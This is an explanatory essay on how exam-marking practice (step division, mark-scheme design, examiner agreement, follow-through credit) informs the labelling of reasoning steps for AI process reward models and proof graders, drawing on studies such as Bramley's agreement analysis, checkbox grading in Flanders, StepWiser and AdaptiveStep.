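Pupils did their rough working in booklets, so the researchers could also mark the no-steps tests much as an examiner would. On the 31 tests in that format, the mean score out of 20 or 21 was 3.8 for answers alone and 8.5 when working also counted. More than half the credit an examiner would have given was for working that the computer did not record.

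The formats with steps recovered most of this credit. The researchers paired pupils of similar ability and compared computer marks on the tests with steps to examiner-style marks on the tests without them. Pupils averaged 0.6 marks more with compulsory steps and 1.2 marks fewer with optional steps. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 25 and 19 pairs the study could have missed a sizeable one. The 95% confidence interval for optional steps runs from 1.4 marks more to 3.8 marks fewer.

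Even if the totals match, they may reflect different skills. McGuire and colleagues point out that the steps tell a pupil how to tackle the question. If the computer prompts for the derivative in the stationary-points question, and then for the values of x where it is zero, the pupil doesn't have to make either of the decisions that earn the method marks, and only has to do the calculus and algebra. When the steps were optional, more than nine in ten pupils asked for them at least once. There was weak evidence that pupils scored higher when the steps were compulsory than when they were optional, which would fit the idea that steps help with strategy.

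Some weaker pupils could show what they knew only when they were given the steps, so it makes sense to provide steps in some tests. But *How can we emulate human marking of students' working*, a short review of research on computer-marked maths, adds that preset steps can force students to use a method they would not have chosen.

Only part of this problem carries over to AI. A developer who divides a finished solution into steps, like the human marker, gives the model no help. But if the developer makes the model answer a fixed series of sub-questions, like the computer, good labels on the resulting steps are only weak evidence that the model could have planned the solution itself.

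### Three steps or nine

In *Automated marking of longer computational questions in engineering subjects* (2023), Pearson and Penna, who teach surveying at Newcastle University, looked for the right number of steps. They compared four pieces of computer-marked coursework in which each student worked with different numbers.

| Topic | Intermediate steps | Students | Mean mark | Standard deviation |
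|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a position from distances | None | 150 | 72% | 35 |
| Finding a position from a bearing and a distance | None | 58 | 46% | 42 |
| Finding a ground distance from map coordinates | 3 | 123 | 64% | 30 |
| Finding a position from angles | 9 | 28 | 87% | 25 |

With no intermediate steps, most students got nearly all the marks or almost none. With nine steps, 24 of the 28 students scored above 70%, and Pearson and Penna concluded that the steps had guided them too much. With three steps, marks still clustered at both ends, but more students scored in between. Pearson and Penna advise splitting a long question into three or four parts and adjusting the number for other subjects.

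The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The assessments differed in topic and in who took them. The mean scores on the two assessments with no steps differ by 26 points, more than the 23 points between the three-step and nine-step assessments. They considered the nine-step topic harder than the two without steps, yet students did better on it, which gives the advice some support. A much better test would have been to give different groups the same question, divided into different numbers of parts.

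They also judged the assessments by whether the marks followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, and supported this standard with their finding that 19 out of 20 sets of overall module marks had followed one. But a module mark usually combines several pieces of work, and totals tend towards a bell curve even when their parts do not. If a class has learned a method well, its marks on a good test of that method should bunch near the top. Even if a bell curve helps with ranking students, it doesn't show whether a step label is right.

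### Dividing by purpose

AI developers can run a better test by dividing one model's solutions in two ways and training a judge on each version. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *StepWiser*. They noticed that a small Qwen model tended to put blank lines around its equations, so cutting at the blank lines separated "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" from the equation it introduced. In their example, this spreads the simplification of one term over five fragments.

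They wrote better rules for dividing solutions: each step should have one purpose, such as setting up an equation or finishing a calculation, and a new step should begin when the purpose changes, for example from solving to checking. A larger model divided correct solutions by these rules, and the small model trained on the results until it could mark the boundaries as it wrote. Its solutions then averaged 6.0 steps instead of 9.6, with little change in length or accuracy.

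The researchers then ran 16 completions from each step and trained judges on two kinds of label. One was the hard label described earlier, and the other depended on how the model's success rate changed over the step. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others were trained with reinforcement learning to write an analysis first. The table gives their average F1 on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first error.

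| Judge | Label | Cut at blank lines | Cut by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Hard label | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Verdict only | Change in success rate | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Analysis, then verdict | Hard label | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Analysis, then verdict | Change in success rate | 31.0 | 36.2 |

Dividing solutions by purpose helped only the judges that wrote an analysis. Xiong and colleagues suggest that dividing this way removes uninformative steps, and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the noise those steps add. Another reason may be that a fragment like "we have:" gives a judge nothing to analyse. With the labels based on change, the gain was 0.6 points on grade-school problems and 9.0 on olympiad problems, so the division seems to matter more when the reasoning is harder to follow.

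The comparison covers only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, so these gains may differ in size for larger models. The reduction in labelling work is easier to rely on. Dividing solutions by purpose reduced the number of steps to label from 5.5 million to 3.5 million, and no judge did noticeably worse.

Better step boundaries can't make up for a poor reward, though. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments that divided solutions by sentence, line break or explicit tag, with rewards from a judge model, rules or measures of uncertainty. None gave a useful training signal on either of two datasets, at any of three model sizes.

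### Dividing where the model is uncertain

Some developers divide a solution into steps using the probability that the model gives each possible next token as it writes. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ends a step wherever the chosen token had an unusually low probability, and sets the threshold so that about 2% of tokens qualify. The 2% comes from an estimate of how much human thinking is deliberate, which is a weak reason for choosing it.

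On maths problems, only 2.7% of their cuts, which mark the points where the model is uncertain, fell at line breaks. Formulas made up less than 4% of the tokens but received 21% of the cuts, and conjunctions received another 29%. If low probability is a sign of a decision, most decisions happen in the middle of a line.

In computer code, cuts were only slightly more common in comments than the comments' length would predict. Liu and colleagues report that 80% of the cuts fell in comments, where the model often plans what to write next, and their table shows that comments contain 74% of the tokens. They state the share of tokens as only 19%, which makes the finding look stronger, but in the table about 20% is the comments' share of lines.

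A PRM trained on these steps was better than two older PRMs at choosing among finished maths solutions in three of four tests. But the PRMs also differed in training data and, in some cases, base model, so the boundaries may not be the reason. A more useful experiment kept each PRM fixed and changed only where in the solution it scored. On grade-school problems, one version of the new PRM picked a right answer 90.5% of the time when it scored at low-probability tokens and 90.2% when it scored at five random positions. Another version did slightly better at random positions. The older PRMs' accuracy fell by a percentage point or less when they scored at random positions instead of line breaks.

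The exact position of the boundaries, then, seems to matter little for choosing among finished solutions. It could matter more for finding an error inside a solution, which this experiment didn't measure.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each token, and the sum covers all of them. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 and three give 1.10. The researchers' usual threshold of 1.0 therefore selects points where the model has roughly three or more serious options. At each point, they continue the solution from the two most likely tokens, which produces a tree of solutions. They then label the fragments by whether the branches end in correct answers. Common words at these points include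 "then", "if", "thus" and "so", where an argument could plausibly change direction.

When Cao and colleagues lowered the threshold from 2.4 to 0.8, accuracy on MATH rose from 49.4% to 58.1%, and the average number of tokens rose from 1,880 to 3,047. Smaller steps may explain the gain in accuracy, but a lower threshold also creates more branches, and so more solutions to choose from, which would tend to raise accuracy even if the labels were no better.

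### Larger steps and longer solutions

A PRM can also learn from steps of more than one size. Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, joined neighbouring steps from PRM800K into pairs, gave each pair the label of its second step, and trained on the pairs before the single steps. Average accuracy in choosing among solutions rose by 0.5 to 3.4 points in every configuration. Larger groups were less reliable. With groups of four, one training method gained nothing on one test set and did worse than the original on another.

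Giving a pair of steps the label of its second step is risky because a wrong step followed by a correct one would count as a correct pair. This is rarely a problem in PRM800K, since its labellers usually stopped at the first error, but it would be in a dataset with labels on every step.

*Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also merges only two steps at a time, because larger groups are hard to label. A group of four might contain one positive step, two negative steps and a neutral one, and no single label clearly fits that mix. Examiners avoid this problem by adding up marks, though a larger total leaves them more room to disagree.

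*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the division into steps fixed and varies how often a PRM checks them. During the search, a model writes several possible continuations, the PRM scores them, and the model continues from the best. Many of the checks seemed redundant, because more than half the time the PRM's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps.

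The best interval between checks depended on the model writing the solution. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest of the three models tested, checking every third step solved about 88% of a set of MATH problems. Checking every step needed about four times as much computation to reach 87.5%. A weaker maths model did best with a check every two steps, and a model without special maths training did best with a check at every step.

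Difficulty had a less consistent effect. Harder MATH problems needed more frequent checks, but less frequent checks often worked better on AIME competition problems, which are harder still. Chen and colleagues suggest that the PRM's scores may be less reliable on AIME problems, or that these problems benefit from a broader search. The interval between checks also changes how many alternatives the search considers, so these results can't isolate the effect of step size.

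The choice matters more for long solutions. Xiong and colleagues found that cutting at blank lines divides the output of most open reasoning models into more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) instead uses larger sections, labelled by human annotators. Its dataset contains 1,236 solutions in maths, programming, science and general reasoning, averaging 4,418 tokens and 16 sections each. Annotators recorded separately whether each section introduced a new strategy, whether it was useful and whether it contained an error.

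The best size for a step may also depend on the kind of reasoning. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a review of verification methods, describes a method that checks formal work one small step at a time but informal argument a paragraph at a time, which is somewhat less precise but more robust.

### Locating an error and judging it

Small steps locate an error more precisely, but they can be harder to judge because a step may end in the middle of a thought. A PRM normally reads the question and everything written so far, but not the rest of that thought. Larger steps are more likely to contain a complete thought, but rejecting one doesn't show which line was wrong.

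Small steps also give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. An average solution in the dataset of long solutions has 16 sections of about 276 tokens, which could instead be divided into about 147 pieces of 30 tokens. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps of either size, and its mistakes are independent, a sound solution passes all 147 checks only 5% of the time (0.98 to the power 147), but passes 16 checks 72% of the time. Sections are longer and probably harder to judge, but the false-alarm rate would have to reach about 17% per section to cancel this advantage. Small steps also require more completions for rollout labels. At eight completions per step, the small pieces would take 1,176 and the sections 128.

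The candidate's solution to the stationary-points question shows how either extreme can mislead. The slip is the missing 9 in line 2.

| | Cut after every term | Cut into two parts |
|---|---|---|
| Division | "The derivative is 3x²", then "− 12x", then "So 3x(x − 4) = 0", and so on | Lines 1 to 4 find x, and line 5 finds the points |
| First piece to look wrong | "So 3x(x − 4) = 0" | Lines 1 to 4 |
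| What the label hides | The slip happened earlier, when the 9 went missing | The methods were sound, and the slip was in one line |

If the solution is cut after every term, a judge who has read as far as "3x² − 12x" can't tell whether "+ 9" will follow. Both terms so far look correct, so the judge marks the next line wrong, even though its factorising is right. Any omission can cause this, because a judge can see that something is missing only once the thought is complete.

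If the solution is cut into two parts, the judge can see the omission, but the label for the part containing it covers work worth four of the five marks. Rejecting that part discards two method marks the candidate earned. A model told to redo it would have to rewrite four lines to correct one.

Xiong and colleagues' rules would probably divide the solution into three parts: finding the derivative, solving for x and finding the points. The error would then fall in the first part, which contains the whole derivative. The developer would still need separate labels for method and accuracy.

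For a long solution, a developer could judge the sections first, then look for the faulty line only in the first section that fails. At the average sizes above, this would take at most 16 judgements on sections and about nine on short pieces, instead of up to 147. The judge could read the whole section before deciding which line is wrong, as an examiner does with a page of working. None of the experiments above tested this, but it would be easy to try on solutions where people have already marked the first error.

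## Writing criteria that markers can apply consistently

Once a developer has decided how to divide a solution, someone has to write criteria for what earns credit in each part. Two labellers who both understand the mathematics can label the same line differently if the criteria are loose, and may both reject a correct line that the writer didn't foresee if the criteria are too narrow. Exam researchers have studied both problems, mostly by comparing the marks that different examiners give to the same answer.

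### Three types of mark scheme

Mark schemes differ in how much they leave to the marker's judgement. An objective scheme gives the only acceptable answer. A points-based scheme lists the things that earn marks, usually one mark each, and the marker has to find them in the candidate's answer. A levels-based scheme describes several standards of work, each worth a mark or a range of marks, and the marker chooses the description that fits best.

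| Type | Question | What the scheme might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What is the derivative of x³? (1 mark) | 3x² |
| Points-based | Find the stationary points of y = x³ − 6x² + 9x + 2. (5 marks) | M1 for attempting to differentiate, A1 for the correct derivative, and so on |
| Levels-based | Explain why a cubic curve never has more than two stationary points. (4 marks) | 4: a complete argument. 2–3: the right idea with a gap. 1: a relevant fact, such as that the derivative is a quadratic. 0: nothing relevant |

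Mathematics exams rely mainly on the first two types, but AI developers who grade whole proofs often use the third, the levels-based scheme. For example, Shao and colleagues used a three-level scale of 1, 0.5 and 0 for their proof verifier.

### Which features go with agreement

In *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, Bramley (2008) examined how features like these relate to agreement. The study covers 38 exam papers from two boards, taken in 2006 by candidates aged 16 to 18 in subjects from mathematics and physics to history and French. During live marking, a team leader re-marks some of each examiner's scripts, which gives a pair of marks for each item (a part of a question with its own marks) on those scripts. Bramley collected over 114,000 of these pairs, kept the 1,012 items with at least ten pairs, and calculated how often the two marks agreed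 exactly for each item.

Median agreement was about 99% on one-mark items. As items carried more marks, agreement fell and varied more from item to item. Agreement was higher on objective items than on points-based items worth the same number of marks, by about 3 percentage points on one-mark items and about 10 on items worth five to nine marks.

Arithmetic explains much of the fall. If two markers agree on each mark with probability p, and the decisions are independent, they agree on all n marks with probability pⁿ. The table compares this prediction with what Bramley found.

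| Marks for the item | Objective: observed | Objective: predicted | Points-based: observed | Points-based: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | – | 96.7% | – |
| 2 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 94.4% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 98.2% | 92.0% | 90.3% |
| 4 | 97.0% | 97.6% | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| 5 | – | – | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| 6 | – | – | 85.0% | 81.5% |

The prediction is close, so the examiners were not much worse at deciding each mark on a long item than on a short one. They disagreed on more of the long items because each one required more decisions. The same will be true of labellers. Two people who give identical labels to 86% of five-step solutions may be judging each step about as consistently as two people who agree on 97% of single steps.

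The exam figures also slightly overstate how well markers would agree on step labels. Two examiners can both give 3 out of 5 while crediting different lines, and the study counts that as agreement. In labels for a PRM it would be a disagreement, because the PRM learns from the label on each line.

Agreement was lower when a scheme listed more acceptable answers than marks. For example, a geography question on why Botswana has a higher death rate than the USA gave three marks for any three of about eight reasons. Agreement was about 4 points lower on such items when they were worth one or two marks, and the gap was larger on longer items. Bramley suggests that each extra comparison gives the marker another chance to make a mistake. He left calculations out of this analysis, so it can't show whether accepting several methods for a calculation has the same effect.

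He expected extra guidance in a scheme, such as "also accept" or "only if", to have effects in both directions, since it clarifies the rule but gives the marker more to remember. On most points-based items, agreement was 2 or 3 points higher where the scheme had such notes, although two-mark items didn't fit the pattern. On objective items it was slightly lower. Naming a specific wrong answer went with lower agreement on objective items too. One possible explanation is that a marker who has settled into scanning for a single answer overlooks the exceptions. Once he had taken account of the number of marks, the type of scheme and the number of acceptable points, neither kind of note helped to predict agreement. (Notes allowing follow-through counted as extra guidance here, though other research has linked them to less accurate marking.)

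Surprisingly, levels-based schemes did no worse than points-based ones on large items. Agreement with levels-based schemes was slightly lower on four-mark items, the same on items worth five to nine marks, and higher on items worth ten or more. The last comparison includes only seven points-based items, and the large levels-based items came from a few subjects. Bramley also suspects that team leaders treat essays differently, leaving an examiner's mark alone unless they seriously disagree with it, which would make agreement on essays look higher than it is.

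These findings are all associations. Nobody rewrote a scheme and measured the effect, and questions worth more marks usually also need more writing and test something different. Some of the schemes may not have been the final versions that examiners used. Agreement was about 6 points higher on items answered with formulas, equations or diagrams than on items needing two or more sentences. This is encouraging for mathematics, but it doesn't show that a labeller would become more consistent if a model replaced its sentences with symbols.

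### Changing the layout of a scheme

In *An experimental investigation of the effects of mark scheme features on marking*, Child, Munro and Benton (2015) changed the layout of the levels-based mark scheme for two questions in an English exam for 16-year-olds, but kept the descriptions of the levels. The new version put each question's levels on a single page, moved guidance next to them, printed key terms in bold and shaded the lower bands. The document shrank from 16 pages to 10.

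The researchers recruited 20 examiners who had never marked this exam paper, paired them by experience and past marking grades, and trained half on each version. Three withdrew, leaving eight with the original and nine with the new layout. Every remaining examiner then marked the same 150 scripts.

| | Original layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| **Question 2 (14 marks)** | | |
| Share of variation in marks due to candidates, not markers | 60% | 58% |
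| Average distance from the principal examiner's mark | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| **Question 4 (40 marks)** | | |
| Share of variation in marks due to candidates, not markers | 48% | 59% |
| Average distance from the principal examiner's mark | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The new layout improved Question 4 on both measures. On Question 2, it made no significant difference to the first measure, and examiners' marks moved slightly further from the principal examiner's. Across both questions, the average distance hardly changed. Part of the improvement came from examiners using a wider range of marks, which made real differences between candidates larger relative to differences between markers.

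With only eight or nine examiners in each group, a few unusually consistent people could account for some of the difference. English essays are also very different from lines of algebra. Still, the experiment shows that reorganising a scheme can affect how consistently examiners mark even when the criteria stay the same, and that a change which helps on one question may not help on another.

### Turning a scheme into checkboxes

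A more direct test for mathematics comes from Flanders. In *Checkbox grading of large-scale mathematics exams with multiple assessors*, Moons, Vandervieren and Colpaert (2025) replaced an ordinary mark scheme with a list of yes/no decisions. The assessor sees a scan of the candidate's handwritten work and ticks the statements that apply, and the computer calculates the mark. In one 2.5-mark question, candidates simplify a fraction of complex numbers. One box gives half a mark for the correct conjugate in the numerator, and another limits the score to zero if there are no intermediate steps. If the assessor leaves the conjugate box unticked, the system warns that later lines will differ from the model answer and need checking individually.

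In the experiment reported in *Semi-automated assessment of handwritten mathematics tasks* (Moons, 2023), ten assessors, all current or former mathematics teachers, marked the same 30 candidates on ten questions using checkboxes. Three months later they marked the same work using the ordinary scheme. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement on the marks was 0.88 with checkboxes and 0.89 without. Agreement differed significantly on only one question, where it was higher with the ordinary scheme.

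Marking with checkboxes took nearly twice as long as marking with the ordinary scheme, at 8.4 minutes per candidate instead of 4.6. The order may explain some of the gap, because the assessors had already seen every script when they used the ordinary scheme. With checkboxes, they also had to tick the same boxes each time a common mistake came up, where an experienced marker would otherwise recognise it and write down the mark.

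So breaking a scheme into small decisions did not make these assessors more consistent, but it did record why each candidate lost marks. That record helps candidates and would help anyone training a PRM. With one, Pala and colleagues would not have had to guess why OpenAI's labellers rejected a step.

Assessors could also add boxes for solutions that the scheme didn't cover. They added 96 to the original 143, but only three described something unexpected in a candidate's solution. Most of the others explained a decision, noted a mathematical error or expressed doubt about whether a box applied. Several assessors found the additions distracting. If a labelling project lets people extend the rubric, someone will probably need to separate the additions that fill real gaps from those that are only comments.

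### Hiding the marks

The checkbox system can also hide how many marks each box is worth. Otherwise, an assessor who feels that a solution deserves 2 out of 3 might adjust the boxes to total 2. In the Flemish experiment, half the assessors marked the even-numbered questions with the marks hidden and the odd-numbered ones with them visible, and the other half did the reverse.

Across the whole exam, agreement on which boxes to tick was 0.72 with the marks hidden and 0.70 with them visible, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the marks were hidden, agreement was significantly better on three questions and significantly worse on one.

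| Question | Marks hidden | Marks visible |
|---|---|---|
| 2: complex numbers in polar form | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 3: modelling with matrices | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 4: matrices of linear equations | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 5: equations of a plane | 0.91 | 0.76 |

Moons and Vandervieren, in *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, think hiding the marks from assessors helps when a scheme is strict. On question 5, students lost a third of the marks for a missing curly bracket. Among assessors marking the same scripts, those who could see this penalty reported the missing bracket much less often than those who couldn't. Question 4 had a complicated scheme, and Moons and Vandervieren suggest that visible marks helped assessors notice when they had scored two similar answers differently.

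This explanation fits the results, but Moons and Vandervieren arrived at it after seeing them. The significance tests account for variation between candidates but not between assessors, and each group had only five assessors. The same five people were the more consistent group on three of the four questions in the table. They were not clearly more consistent on those questions when everyone used the ordinary scheme, which makes it less likely that they were simply better markers. All ten assessors preferred to see the marks.

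AI labellers may face a similar temptation. A labeller who knows that a negative label will cause a long and mostly sensible solution to be rejected has a reason to overlook a small slip. A developer could ask labellers to record what they see, for example "a term is missing from the derivative", and decide later how much each error counts. The developer could then change the penalty without paying anyone to label the solutions again.

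### When a candidate uses another method

No list of criteria will cover everything that candidates do. For example, a candidate can find the stationary points of y = x³ − 6x² + 9x + 2 without differentiating. At a stationary point, a horizontal line y = k touches this curve, so the cubic y − k has a repeated root and must equal (x − a)²(x − b) for some a and b. Multiplying this out and comparing coefficients gives 2a + b = 6 and a² + 2ab = 9. Eliminating b leaves 3a² − 12a + 9 = 0, so a is 1 or 3, as before. A marker who strictly followed a scheme beginning "M1 for attempting to differentiate" could give this solution no marks.

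Qualifications Scotland deals with this by writing two schemes side by side. The generic scheme gives the reason for each mark, such as "complete the square", and the illustrative scheme shows what that usually looks like on the page. Markers normally use the illustrative scheme and turn to the generic one only when a candidate uses a method the illustrations don't cover. Candidates may use any correct method unless the question requires or rules out a particular one.

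The Scottish instructions also include "Commonly Observed Responses", which are examples of candidates' working with the marks they earn. One question in 2026 asks candidates to write 2x² + 20x + 3 in completed square form, which is 2(x + 5)² − 47. A candidate who writes only the answer gets two of the three marks, but one who then multiplies it out to check it gets all three. That ruling would be hard to predict from the generic scheme, whose last mark is for working out the constant and writing the result in the required form.

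Boards can include examples like this because they finish their schemes late. Senior examiners mark a sample of real scripts and make their last changes to the scheme at the standardisation meeting, before most of the marking starts. If a marker still can't tell how the rules apply to a response, the Scottish instructions require them to ask their team leader.

A board could avoid much of this work by accepting only one method, and its markers might well agree more often. But Bramley warns that changing a mark scheme to raise agreement can easily change what the exam measures. His example is a two-mark question asking for two types of rock, where the scheme accepts any two of igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. If the question instead asked for two types other than igneous, only sedimentary and metamorphic would be correct, and agreement should rise. But a pupil who knows only igneous and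 one other type would now get one mark instead of two.

The same objection applies to an AI rubric that requires differentiation. Two labellers could agree perfectly that the repeated-root solution fails, and the model would learn to avoid a valid method. The developer could not detect this problem from a high agreement figure, so agreement should never be the only test of a rubric.

### General and problem-specific rubrics for proofs

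AI developers have to choose between one rubric for every problem and a new rubric for each. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) shows how much a general rubric can specify. Its judges pass a proof that would earn at least 5 out of 7 in full marking, so they forgive a small computational slip that is easy to fix. They fail a proof if the solver calls a step trivial when it isn't immediately obvious, or omits long algebra even after outlining the method. The solver may cite a theorem that a reader can immediately find online, such as one with a Wikipedia article.

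Rules like these work for pass or fail, but partial credit is harder because a general rubric can't define what counts as progress on a particular problem. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a general scale from 0 to 7, with levels such as "minor progress" for 2 and "one small flaw" for 5. On AI-written solutions to problems from two 2025 olympiads, the model's mark was within one point of the human mark only 32% of the time. Giving every solution the most common mark would have come that close 56% of the time. The model was mostly too generous to weak and incomplete solutions, and marked nearly complete ones more accurately.

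Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested how much a marking scheme written for the specific problem helps a grader. They collected 145 competition problems and 435 AI-written proofs, which human experts scored out of 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from one or more reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality.

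One of these schemes, for a problem about the roots of polynomials, gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 for each of three later results. The last result is a lemma, for which the scheme accepts either of two standard proofs. An examiner would recognise this as points-based marking. But the scheme also caps the score if certain parts are missing and takes off a point for minor gaps, which the Scottish rule against deductions would not allow.

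Ma and colleagues then gave six models different combinations of the scheme and the reference solutions. The table shows how far, on average, each model's marks were from the experts' on the seven-point scale.

| Grading model | Neither | Reference solutions only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
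| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Every model did better with the scheme than with the reference solutions. Adding reference solutions to the scheme helped only o3, though most of the differences between the last two columns are small compared with their margins of error. When the models had neither, they all gave marks that were too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average.

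The comparison overstates the benefit of the schemes because the experts used the same schemes to set the marks. A model that follows a scheme will tend to agree with experts who followed it too, even if the scheme is poor. A fairer test would compare the models with experts who marked without it. These models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may gain less from a scheme. Even so, a gain this large on all six models is unlikely to come entirely from using the same schemes as the experts.

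*QEDBENCH* (2026) combines the two approaches for university-level proofs. It uses the same six scores for every problem (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1) but adapts the description of each score to the problem. A score of 0.25 means the proof has a fundamental logical failure, while 0.9 means its only fault is in the explanation. The 48 expert evaluators also marked where each error occurred and justified their scores.

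### Reference solutions and other valid routes

A reference solution helps a grader see where a proof is going, but it can also make a different approach look wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compares the marks that several models gave to answers to school and textbook physics questions when they had a correct solution, a deliberately false one or none. The correlation between Claude's marks and the human ranking of the answers was 0.89 with the correct solution and 0.72 with the false one. In some cases a model gave a correct answer almost no marks because it differed from the false reference.

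That experiment used wrong references rather than unusual methods, so it doesn't measure how often models penalise a valid alternative. But a model that rejects a correct answer because it differs from a false reference may also reject an unfamiliar proof because it differs from the standard solution.

The simplest remedy is to instruct markers to accept valid proofs that differ from the reference solution. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tells the model to treat the marking scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script", and not to require the same order, lemmas or technique. Evaluators for *QEDBENCH* had to give full credit to any logically complete proof, whether or not it resembled the reference. Ma and colleagues gave their human experts a similar instruction, and on proofs with more than one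 marker, 87.5% of the marks were within a point of each other. Experts can evidently have some freedom without disagreeing widely, although agreement within a point on a seven-point scale is a much looser standard than exact agreement.

Mahdavi and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by collecting many reference solutions. Their system works in five stages:

1. It groups the reference solutions by approach.
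2. It finds the group closest to the solution it has to mark.
3. It breaks a reference from that group into main steps, each built around a key idea.
4. It divides seven points among those steps.
5. It looks for errors and awards the points.

The system in effect writes a separate illustrative scheme for each known method, and its marks reportedly agreed with human marks better than those from the general scale did. The scheme fits the repeated-root solution well if somebody has already posted a similar solution. If nobody has, the system still picks the closest group and builds a rubric around the wrong method.

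A generic scheme covers that gap, because its reasons for awarding marks don't depend on the method used. Developers could also copy the boards' late revisions by collecting correct solutions that use different methods and marking them with the draft rubric before labelling starts. Any correct solution that loses marks points to a fault in the rubric. This check needs only a handful of solutions per problem.

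### A sample rubric

The rubric below applies these ideas to the stationary-points question. The second column gives the generic scheme, and the third and fourth illustrate it for each method. The labeller puts each mark beside the line that earns it.

| Mark | Criterion for any method | If differentiating | If using a repeated root | Do not credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Starts a method that could find where the tangent is horizontal | Lowers the power of x by one in at least two terms | Sets y − k equal to (x − a)²(x − b) and starts to expand | "The gradient is zero", with nothing further |
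| A1 | Gets the correct result from that method | 3x² − 12x + 9 | 2a + b = 6 and a² + 2ab = 9 | 3x² − 12x |
| M1 | Uses that result to form an equation in one unknown, and tries to solve it | Sets the derivative found to zero, then factorises or uses the formula | Eliminates b, then solves for a | Values of x that don't come from the equation shown |
| A1 | Finds both values of x | x = 1 and x = 3 | a = 1 and a = 3 | Only one value |
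| A1 | Finds both points | (1, 6) and (3, 2) | (1, 6) and (3, 2) | Values of y matched to the wrong x |

Three notes go with it:

- If neither method column fits, use the criterion column. If that doesn't settle the matter, refer the solution to a senior labeller, who adds the ruling to the rubric.
- Give no marks for correct points without working, because the purpose is to label the working.
- Record the reason for every mark withheld.

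Some of these choices are arbitrary. The rule about two terms, for example, could have required three, but labellers can apply either version more consistently than "a reasonable attempt to differentiate". Under this rubric, the candidate who dropped the 9 earns M1 A0 M1 for the first three marks. The rubric still needs a rule for the last two marks, which depend on how much credit to give for correct work on a wrong derivative.

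## Labelling the steps that follow a mistake

The sample rubric left open the two marks for correct work based on a wrong derivative. Exam boards have detailed rules for such marks. Most AI developers either leave the steps after a mistake unlabelled or label them all as wrong.

### The follow-through procedure

To give follow-through credit, a marker:

1. finds the first error and withholds the mark for that result
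2. takes the wrong value as given
3. works out what should follow from it
4. gives credit for later work that matches, and starts again from stage 1 if a new error appears.

In the stationary-points solution, the first error is the derivative 3x² − 12x. Every later line follows correctly from it. If the last point had been (4, 8), the marker would have found a second error and withheld a second mark.

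Numbas' *Adaptive marking based on answers to other question parts* describes how the assessment software that Pearson and Penna used does the same thing automatically. The question writer stores each intermediate result as a variable. When a student gives a wrong value, the program substitutes it for the right one, recalculates everything that depends on it, and compares the student's next answer with the new result. This works only if the later answer is a function of the earlier one. The program also can't identify how the student went wrong, so it treats a sign slip and a completely wrong formula the same way.

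The question writer has to decide how to mark a student who gives a wrong value and then the originally correct answer. Numbas can accept that answer or require the student's answers to agree with each other. After the wrong expression 3x² − 12x, the line "So x = 1 or x = 3" would pass under the first setting and fail under the second. The stricter setting matches the consistency label that Pala and colleagues use, and it is better for labelling reasoning because nothing on the page supports the values 1 and 3.

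### Limits that exam boards set

AQA allows follow-through on an accuracy mark only if the mark is labelled A1ft, and it states in each scheme which earlier marks the candidate needs. A candidate who relies on an A1ft can't get full marks for the question, but if the question has separate parts, they can still get full marks for the later part.

The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a school-leaving diploma in many countries, gives more weight to how a question is divided into parts. Under its *Mathematics applications and interpretation paper 1 TZ1 SL markscheme*, work that uses an error can't earn any further A marks in the same part, though examiners may still give it M marks. In the next part, follow-through work can earn full marks. The stationary-points candidate would therefore get 2 out of 5 if the question had only one part, and up to 4 if part (a) asked for the derivative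 and part (b) for the points. AI solutions are rarely divided into parts, so a developer who copied this rule would first have to decide where each part ends.

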